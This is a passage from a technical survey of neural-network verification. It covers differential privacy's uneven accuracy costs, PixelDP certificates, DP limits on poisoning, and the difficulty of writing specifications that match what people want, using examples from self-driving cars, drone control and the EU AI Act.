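Private training lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) reduced only the number of 8s in the MNIST training set, from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training still reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 and δ = 10⁻⁶, accuracy on 2s fell only to 98%, but accuracy on 8s fell to 77%, a loss that average accuracy would largely hide.

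Clipping and noise together cause the loss; with either one alone, accuracy on 8s was 93%. A random batch of 256 pictures contains only two or three 8s, and the network misclassifies them more often at first, so their gradients are longer. Without clipping or noise, the average gradient started at a length of about 12 for the 8s and below 3 for common digits. Clipping at length 1 therefore shortens the gradients of the 8s more. After clipping, the gradients of the 8s in a batch can add up to a length of at most about 3, compared with 28 for the roughly 28 pictures of each common digit, and the noise is the same for both.

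If the developer clips without adding noise, the short gradients still point in a useful direction, and the network learns the 8s, though slowly. The long gradients outweigh the noise if the developer doesn't clip them. With both clipping and noise, the average gradient for the 8s rose to 170 before clipping and was still 110 after 60 passes through the data. More training didn't close the gap, and it increased the privacy loss.

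Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern outside MNIST. In a gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. In a classifier that labels tweets as positive or negative, it reduced accuracy more for tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of the 61,000 examples. Group size wasn't the only cause, since a private classifier of plants and animals did well on reptiles even though its training data included relatively few of them.

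The usual remedies for small groups are to repeat their records or give them more weight. Under DP-SGD, this also increases how much one person can affect the result, so the same noise no longer guarantees the same ε. Larger batches narrowed the gap on MNIST but increased ε.

Differential privacy by definition limits what a network can learn from very small groups. Suppose five patients in the training set have a rare disease, and ε = 0.1 with δ = 0. By the group rule, including their records can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. If a network trained without them has a 10% chance of recognising a new case, one trained with them has at most a 16.5% chance. For 500 records at ε = 6.23, the limit is far too loose to explain the loss for the 8s. Most of that loss comes from DP-SGD, so a better private method could reduce it.

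*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) set out to find such a method. Later work by Esipova and colleagues, which *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses in its experiments, measures the cost of privacy for each group k as

cost(k) = accuracy without privacy − expected accuracy with privacy,

and tries to make the costs equal. In the MNIST experiment, the cost was 20 points for 8s and 1 point for 2s, a gap of 19. This measure needs care, because a method could close the gap by making the classifier 20 points worse on 2s as well. It is more informative to report the accuracy of each group next to the gap.

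### Treating pixels as records

Privacy and robustness both limit how far a small change in one thing can alter another. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, used this similarity to turn a privacy guarantee into a robustness certificate. In their method, PixelDP, a picture takes the place of the dataset and its pixels take the place of the records. Two pictures are neighbours if they are within distance r of each other. The network adds noise to the picture or to the output of an early layer, so its score for each label is random, and the noise is large enough to satisfy

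P(score_k(x) > t) ≤ e^ε · P(score_k(x′) > t) + δ, for all neighbours x and x′ and every t.

Scores lie between 0 and 1. Adding up this inequality over all thresholds t in that range gives a limit on the average score E_k:

E_k(x) ≤ e^ε · E_k(x′) + δ.

The classifier returns the label with the highest average score. A perturbation can lower the top score to no less than (E_k(x) − δ)/e^ε, and raise any other score to no more than e^ε · E_j(x) + δ. The label can't change if the first number is larger than the second, which means that

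E_k(x) > e^(2ε) · E_j(x) + (1 + e^ε)δ, for every other label j.

Lecuyer and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. With these values, if the top label has an average score of 0.85 and the next one 0.08, then after any perturbation within r the top label's score is at least 0.80/2.72 = 0.294 and the other's is at most 0.08 × 2.72 + 0.05 = 0.267. The label is therefore certified.

Processing after the noise is added can't weaken a privacy guarantee, so the rest of the network can be as large and complex as the developer likes. Lecuyer and colleagues put a small noisy network in front of an existing ImageNet classifier. Ordinary accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%, and they certified correct labels for 59% of test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.09. Certifying an image typically took 300 noisy runs.

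Randomized smoothing certifies a larger radius than PixelDP with the same noise. For r = 0.1 in the example above, PixelDP's formula requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.25. With that noise and the same two scores, the smoothing formula certifies a radius of about 0.31.

PixelDP gives no privacy to the people in the training data. Its guarantee limits how much a network's output can change when the input picture changes slightly, whereas private training limits how much the output for a given picture can change when one training record changes. Song and colleagues tested a network with this kind of noise layer and found that it leaked more information about which examples were in its training data than an ordinary network did.

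### Poisoned training records

The same inequality also limits the effect of poisoned data, if the records are training records again. Let E(D) be the probability, over the randomness of training, that a classifier trained on D gives a certain label to a certain picture. If an attacker changes k records, the group rule gives, for δ = 0,

E(D′) ≤ e^(kε) · E(D).

Suppose ε = 0.5 and a classifier trained on clean data has a 5% chance of mislabelling a picture of a stop sign. One poisoned record can raise this to at most 8.2%, and three records to at most 22%. With six records, the limit passes 100% and gives no protection. The limit also covers backdoors, because the picture can carry the attacker's trigger.

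This protects against a changed training set but not a changed picture. If the attacker leaves the training data alone and perturbs the stop sign afterwards, the inequality guarantees only that the new picture's label also depends little on any single training record. The limit is on the probability of an error, so a particular trained network may still be wrong. A developer could train many private networks and let them vote, but releasing all of them would use up more of the privacy budget.

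### Meeting several requirements at once

Few methods aim at several of these guarantees together. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) combines private training with a robustness certificate based on PixelDP's inequality. Such a combination must treat a training picture and its adversarial copies as one record, since they all reveal information about the same person. The interval bounds of *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) also serve several purposes, but these all concern changes to the training data, not to the picture being classified.

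In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, one simple classifier can meet several requirements. Suppose a developer uses only the strong feature and has to learn from 1,000 private records whether it usually agrees or disagrees with the label. The developer counts the records where it agrees, adds random noise with an average size of 1, and chooses "agrees" if the result is above 500. One record changes the count by at most 1, so this procedure is differentially private with ε = 1 and δ = 0. The count will be around 950, and the chance that the noise reverses the choice is less than one in 10¹⁹⁰.

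The resulting classifier is private, robust for every r below 1, and invariant to any change in the weak features. It also resists poisoning well, because an attacker would have to change about 450 records to reverse the choice. The group rule gives almost the same number, because e^(kε) has to scale up a tiny initial probability, whereas in the stop sign example the initial probability was 5%.

The robust and private classifier is 95% accurate, compared with 99.87% for the fragile classifier. It mislabels every input whose strong feature is wrong, while the fragile classifier gets nearly all of these right. If those inputs came from one group of people, the robust and private classifier would be wrong about every member of that group.

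## How far a specification captures what is wanted

The classifier in the last example met every requirement its developer had written down, but people might still not want to use it. A proof shows only that a classifier meets its written requirements, so it is worth checking how closely those requirements match what people want.

### Mistakes of different sizes

Robustness does not distinguish between wrong labels, so Qin and colleagues limited the expected label distance instead. For CIFAR-10, they took the distances from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. "Cat" and "dog" are four links apart, through "feline", "carnivore" and "canine". WordNet's similarity score is 1 divided by one more than the number of links, here 1/5, and subtracting it from 1/3 gives a distance of 0.13. Two animals or two vehicles are at most 0.22 apart by this measure, and an animal and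 a vehicle are at least 0.26 apart, so the threshold of 0.23 lies between these values.

The altered cat photograph from the first section violated robustness because its label changed to "dog". Its logits of 3.0, 3.4 and 0.9 give probabilities of about 38% for cat, 57% for dog and 5% for truck. Its expected distance is therefore

0.57 × 0.13 + 0.05 × 0.28 ≈ 0.09,

which is well within the limit. If the classifier were certain that the cat was a truck, the distance would be 0.28 and the picture would violate the specification.

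The limit applies to an average, though, so it is weaker than it looks. If the classifier gives "truck" a probability of 80% and "cat" 20%, the expected distance is 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224, so the picture passes even though its label is "truck". A classifier that has learned nothing and always gives each of the ten labels a probability of 10% also satisfies the specification, for every image and every radius. Its expected distance is highest for aeroplanes, at 0.225, which is within the limit.

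Low confidence may partly explain why the network provably met the limit on 93.5% of test images. The same network provably keeps the correct label on only 24.61% of them at 8/255. A better specification would set the distance to 0 within each group and 1 between animals and vehicles, with a threshold of 0.05. This would limit the total probability of the wrong group to 5%, so the classifier that always gives every class 10% would fail. The formula for F stays the same, so the same verifier can check the new specification.

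The other specification concerns a system that adds up handwritten numbers, where only the total matters. For two pictures x₁ and x₂ of the digits i₁ and i₂, the expected error in the sum must be at most 1:

Σ P(j₁ | x₁) · P(j₂ | x₂) · |j₁ + j₂ − i₁ − i₂| ≤ 1, where the sum is over all pairs of labels j₁ and j₂.

Suppose the digits are 3 and 5. The classifier reads the 3 correctly with 90% probability and otherwise as an 8, and reads the 5 correctly with 80% probability and otherwise as a 6. The error is then 1 with 18% probability, 5 with 8% probability, and 6 with 2% probability. The expected error is 0.18 + 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.70, so the specification holds.

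The specification would also hold if the classifier read both digits as 4 with certainty, because the two errors cancel. That is acceptable if nobody needs the separate amounts. A 10% chance of reading a 0 as a 9 also passes, with an expected error of only 0.9, and a bookkeeper might object more to that.

The sum is much harder to verify than the label distance, as the gaps in the first section showed, probably because convex relaxation gets looser as more probabilities are multiplied. An appendix to the same paper gives larger undecided shares for the sum than the main text does, 4.2% at 2/255 and 19.9% at 6/255. With four digits, the undecided share at 2/255 was 26.1%. Even without perturbation, the share of cases that met the limit fell from 72.6% for two digits to 53.3% for four, and a page of accounts has far more digits than that.

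### Pictures outside the test set

Most proofs cover only balls around known images, and these balls leave out almost every image the classifier will receive. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that balls around the MNIST training images contain none of the test images. Two people's handwritten 1s nearly always differ in at least one pixel by much more than the usual radius, which is enough to put each outside the other's ball. A developer can run the verifier on each new image, but nobody has labelled that image, so a proof shows only that the classifier gives the same label throughout the ball, not that the label is correct.

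Geng and colleagues define the input set by which ReLUs are active inside the network. A ReLU is active if its output is positive. For each digit, they find the ReLUs that are active on at least 99% of that digit's training images and those that are inactive on at least 99% of them. These form the digit's activation pattern. The specification for the digit 1 is that every input that follows its pattern, anywhere in the input space, gets the label 1. An ordinary verifier can check this, because fixing a ReLU as active or inactive adds only linear conditions, and the verifier no longer has to consider both cases for that ReLU.

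The required share of 99% is adjustable. Lowering it adds more ReLUs to the pattern, so fewer images follow it. For the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, the results were:

| Required share | Images of 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

The verifier proved the specification at 99%, so one proof covers 84% of the test images of this digit. At 100%, the pattern is too loose, and some inputs that follow it get other labels.

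*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that many of the ReLUs in these patterns are unnecessary. Its basic method drops one ReLU at a time and leaves it out if the verifier can still prove the specification. For the digit 0, this shortened the pattern from 751 ReLUs to 480 and raised its coverage of test images from 71.51% to 98.78%. For the digits 1 and 4, the shorter patterns covered 98.59% and 97.45%. The method called the verifier more than 700 times per digit, on a network with about a thousand ReLUs. For VGG-19, a large photograph classifier, the researchers could only estimate patterns, because no verifier could check them.

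The 2022 paper seems too generous in suggesting that a verified pattern could serve, to some extent, as a definition of the digit 1 that a computer can check. If the network is accurate, the set of all inputs for which the logit for 1 is the highest covers nearly all the test images of 1, but a proof that the network labels every input in this set 1 only restates how the network chooses labels. Proving something about activation patterns is not trivial, because they use hidden ReLUs, but they too only describe inputs that this network labels 1, whether or not those inputs are pictures of a 1. If a meaningless picture follows the pattern, the proof guarantees that the network will label it 1.

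Patterns are more useful for flagging doubtful inputs. The researchers proved that no input can follow the 99% patterns of two different digits. A picture that follows none of them could be sent to a person, much as a classifier with the extra output ⊥ declines to answer. But the proof doesn't rule out an attacker altering a 7 until it follows the pattern for 1.

### Putting the simulator into the proof

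Companies that build self-driving cars often train and test their software on simulated pictures. A simulator produces these pictures from a list of settings, such as the weather and the number and positions of pedestrians. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, in *CAMUS*, propose to include the simulator in the specification. If G turns a scene s into a picture, the requirement becomes

F(s, f(G(s))) ≤ 0, for every scene s.

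F can now refer to the pedestrians directly, because their positions are part of s. Nobody has to define what a pedestrian looks like, since the simulator's program already describes one. The proof would also cover every scene the simulator could produce, including combinations that no tester would think of. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky.

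The researchers tested the idea on black-and-white pictures in which each white pixel was an obstacle. The network had to output "change direction" whenever the bottom half contained an obstacle. For pictures of 7 × 7 pixels, a general-purpose solver proved in 434 seconds that the network always did so, while three other solvers failed to finish within an hour. The researchers counted only 19,650 possible pictures of this kind, few enough to run through the network one by one. The experiment therefore shows that the specification can be written and proved, but not that the method works for a real simulator. The researchers had not yet built a way to translate a simulator's program into logical formulas.

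Like a proof over a generator's inputs, this proof covers only pictures that the simulator can produce, so those pictures must look real and include the situations the car will meet.

### Specifying the car instead of the classifier

Seshia and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to write a specification for a task that imitates human perception. A pedestrian has no more of a mathematical definition than a cat does. A car, however, is an engineered product, and engineers can say precisely what it has to do. For an automatic braking system, Seshia and colleagues write

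at all times: the car is moving ⟹ distance to every obstacle > Δ,

where Δ is a fixed safety margin. The condition mentions only positions and motion, which a model of the road already contains, so it needs no account of what obstacles look like to a camera.

It also separates errors that matter from errors that don't. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. With Δ = 2 metres, it has to start braking more than 27 metres before a stationary obstacle. If the camera takes ten pictures per second, starting 40 metres away, it takes seven before that point, at 40, 38, 36 and so on down to 28 metres. If the brakes respond at once, the classifier needs to recognise the obstacle in only one of them. An adversarial example that fools it at 36 metres violates robustness, but causes no accident unless the classifier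 also misses the obstacle in the other six pictures.

The condition is incomplete, because a car that never moves satisfies it. So does a car that brakes for every shadow, as long as it stops in time. Engineers can add a requirement that the car make progress when the road is clear, which, like the original condition, is about the car's behavior rather than pictures.

The larger difficulty arises when engineers try to prove the condition. They normally verify a complicated system in parts, giving each part its own specification and showing that the parts together meet the overall one. For the braking system, this requires a specification for the classifier, such as "recognise the obstacle in at least one of these seven pictures". But someone must then define the set of all possible pictures of obstacles at those distances, which the approach was meant to avoid. Seshia and colleagues can work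 backwards from the car's requirement to find conditions on the classifier's inputs under which a wrong label would be dangerous. They describe these conditions as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network, so the conditions improve testing but do not provide a proof.

Simulators offer a partial way around this. Girard-Satabin and colleagues split the software into a perception part, which recovers the scene from the picture, and a reasoning part, which decides what to do. The perception part then has a specification of its own:

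‖s − p(G(s))‖ ≤ e, for every scene s,

where p(G(s)) is the recovered scene and e is a tolerance. If perception always locates an obstacle to within 1 metre, the braking rule can allow for that metre and start braking when the measured distance is 28 metres instead of 27. Engineers would have to prove the perception part only once, and could then verify a different reasoning part for each country's traffic rules. All of this holds only for simulated pictures.

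Seshia and colleagues also suggest defining robustness over scenes, so that similar scenes should give similar outputs even if their images differ in thousands of pixels. For example, two scenes might show the same street with a cyclist half a metre further along in one of them. This definition describes a real road better than a limit on pixel changes does, but someone has to decide which scenes count as similar and supply a program that renders them.

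### From the world to the network's inputs

Engineers who can state a requirement exactly still have to translate it into conditions on the network's numerical inputs. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes this translation for a small drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. A network steers the simulated drone by shifting its centre of mass. The network has only six inputs, which describe the drone's speed, rotation, pitch and position, so there is no problem of perception.

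The drone should follow a straight line on which its height x₆ equals −x₅, where x₅ is its horizontal position. The ideal requirement was that, from any starting state, the drone stays close to this line after some time t*:

|x₆(t) + x₅(t)| ≤ y*, for every t ≥ t*.

No available tool could check this requirement. Marabou verifies neural networks but can't handle the differential equations of flight. CORA can calculate where a moving system can go, but only over a limited time. The researchers therefore replaced the requirement with two weaker tasks.

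Kessler and colleagues used Marabou to check only the network's commands. One property was that the network always outputs a pitch-down command when the drone is at least y* above the line. The smallest y* for which they could prove this was 46 with ordinary training and 27 with specialised training. For the matching property below the line, it was 42 with every training method. For comparison, the drone's horizontal position ranged from about 0.5 to 42. The researchers call the proven region too wide to be useful in practice. Even a proof with a small y* would cover only the commands, and a drone that receives the right command may still not return to the line.

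CORA was used to check the flight itself, but only for 20 seconds. The equations had to be simplified, and some calculations took more than eight hours. The network with adversarial training provably ended within a distance of 2 from the line, while the ordinary network didn't. The proof covers a range of starting heights but fixes the other five starting values exactly, and no real launch would match all five.

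The inputs' different scales also caused trouble. The pitch angle varied by less than 1 radian and the horizontal position by about 41, so a ball with the same radius for both would be far too small for one or too large for the other. Developers usually rescale all inputs to lie between 0 and 1, so that a radius of 0.01 means about half a degree of pitch and 0.4 units of distance. Every condition then has to be rescaled too. If u₅ is the rescaled position, x₅ = 0.48 + 41.22·u₅, and the height has its own formula. Writing the line as u₆ = −u₅ specifies a different line, and a verifier could correctly prove that the drone follows the wrong one. Vehicle, the language in which the researchers wrote their properties for Marabou, is designed to help with such conversions. CORA didn't support rescaling, so the researchers added it to the network as extra layers.

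Kessler and colleagues weakened one of their properties considerably when they translated it for Marabou. They wanted Lipschitz robustness, which limits the change in output to L times the distance the input moves. Marabou couldn't express that distance, so they limited the change to L/r instead, where r is the radius of the ball around each training point. With L and r both 0.01, Lipschitz robustness allows a change of at most 0.0001, while the replacement allows a change of 1. If the output is rescaled like the inputs, 1 is its entire range, so it isn't surprising that the property held around every training point at this setting. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that their version is weaker. The code printed in the paper also omits the absolute value, so it limits the change in only one direction.

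### Learning the specification

People can often judge a result they couldn't have defined in advance. Kohli and colleagues therefore expect that developers will need systems that start from a partial specification written by people and learn the rest from feedback on their behaviour. The label distances are well suited to this approach. By WordNet's count of links, a bird is closer to a frog (0.08) than a cat is to a dog (0.13), and most people would probably disagree. A developer could show people pairs of mistakes, ask which is worse, and choose distances that fit the answers. Ten labels have only 45 distances between them, so the number of questions would be manageable.

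Other methods derive specifications from data or existing software. *AutoSpec* (2024) generates them from data, because writing them by hand is laborious and error-prone. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives them from reference algorithms for tasks such as choosing the quality of streamed video. The paper notes that, unlike activation patterns, these specifications can apply to more than one network and experts can check them against what they know of the task. This is an advantage, but the method needs a trustworthy algorithm for the task, and there is none for recognising cats.

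The main objection to a learned specification is that it can be wrong. Like the classifier, it comes from a limited number of examples, and a verifier that uses it proves only that the two agree. The activation patterns had such errors. With the required share at 100%, the pattern for 0 admitted 20 test images of other digits and missed 13 of the 980 zeros. Training a network to satisfy a faulty specification can make matters worse, because the network may exploit the faults. To find out how often the specification is wrong, developers have to compare it with people's judgements on a test set, which again gives only an average.

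This problem is less serious when people can inspect what was learned. A person can read through 45 distances and notice that frogs are too close to birds, but cannot tell from a list of 480 ReLUs which pictures it wrongly admits. Learning therefore seems most useful for proposing short specifications that people then correct.

### What standards and law require

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to choose and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It doesn't set a radius or a certified accuracy that every product must reach.

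Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is broader and less exact than a formal specification. It contains no formula and requires no proof. High-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. A company that sells a skin-cancer classifier could offer a robustness certificate at 2/255 as part of its evidence, but it would still have to explain why changes of that size are the ones that matter for photographs taken in a clinic.
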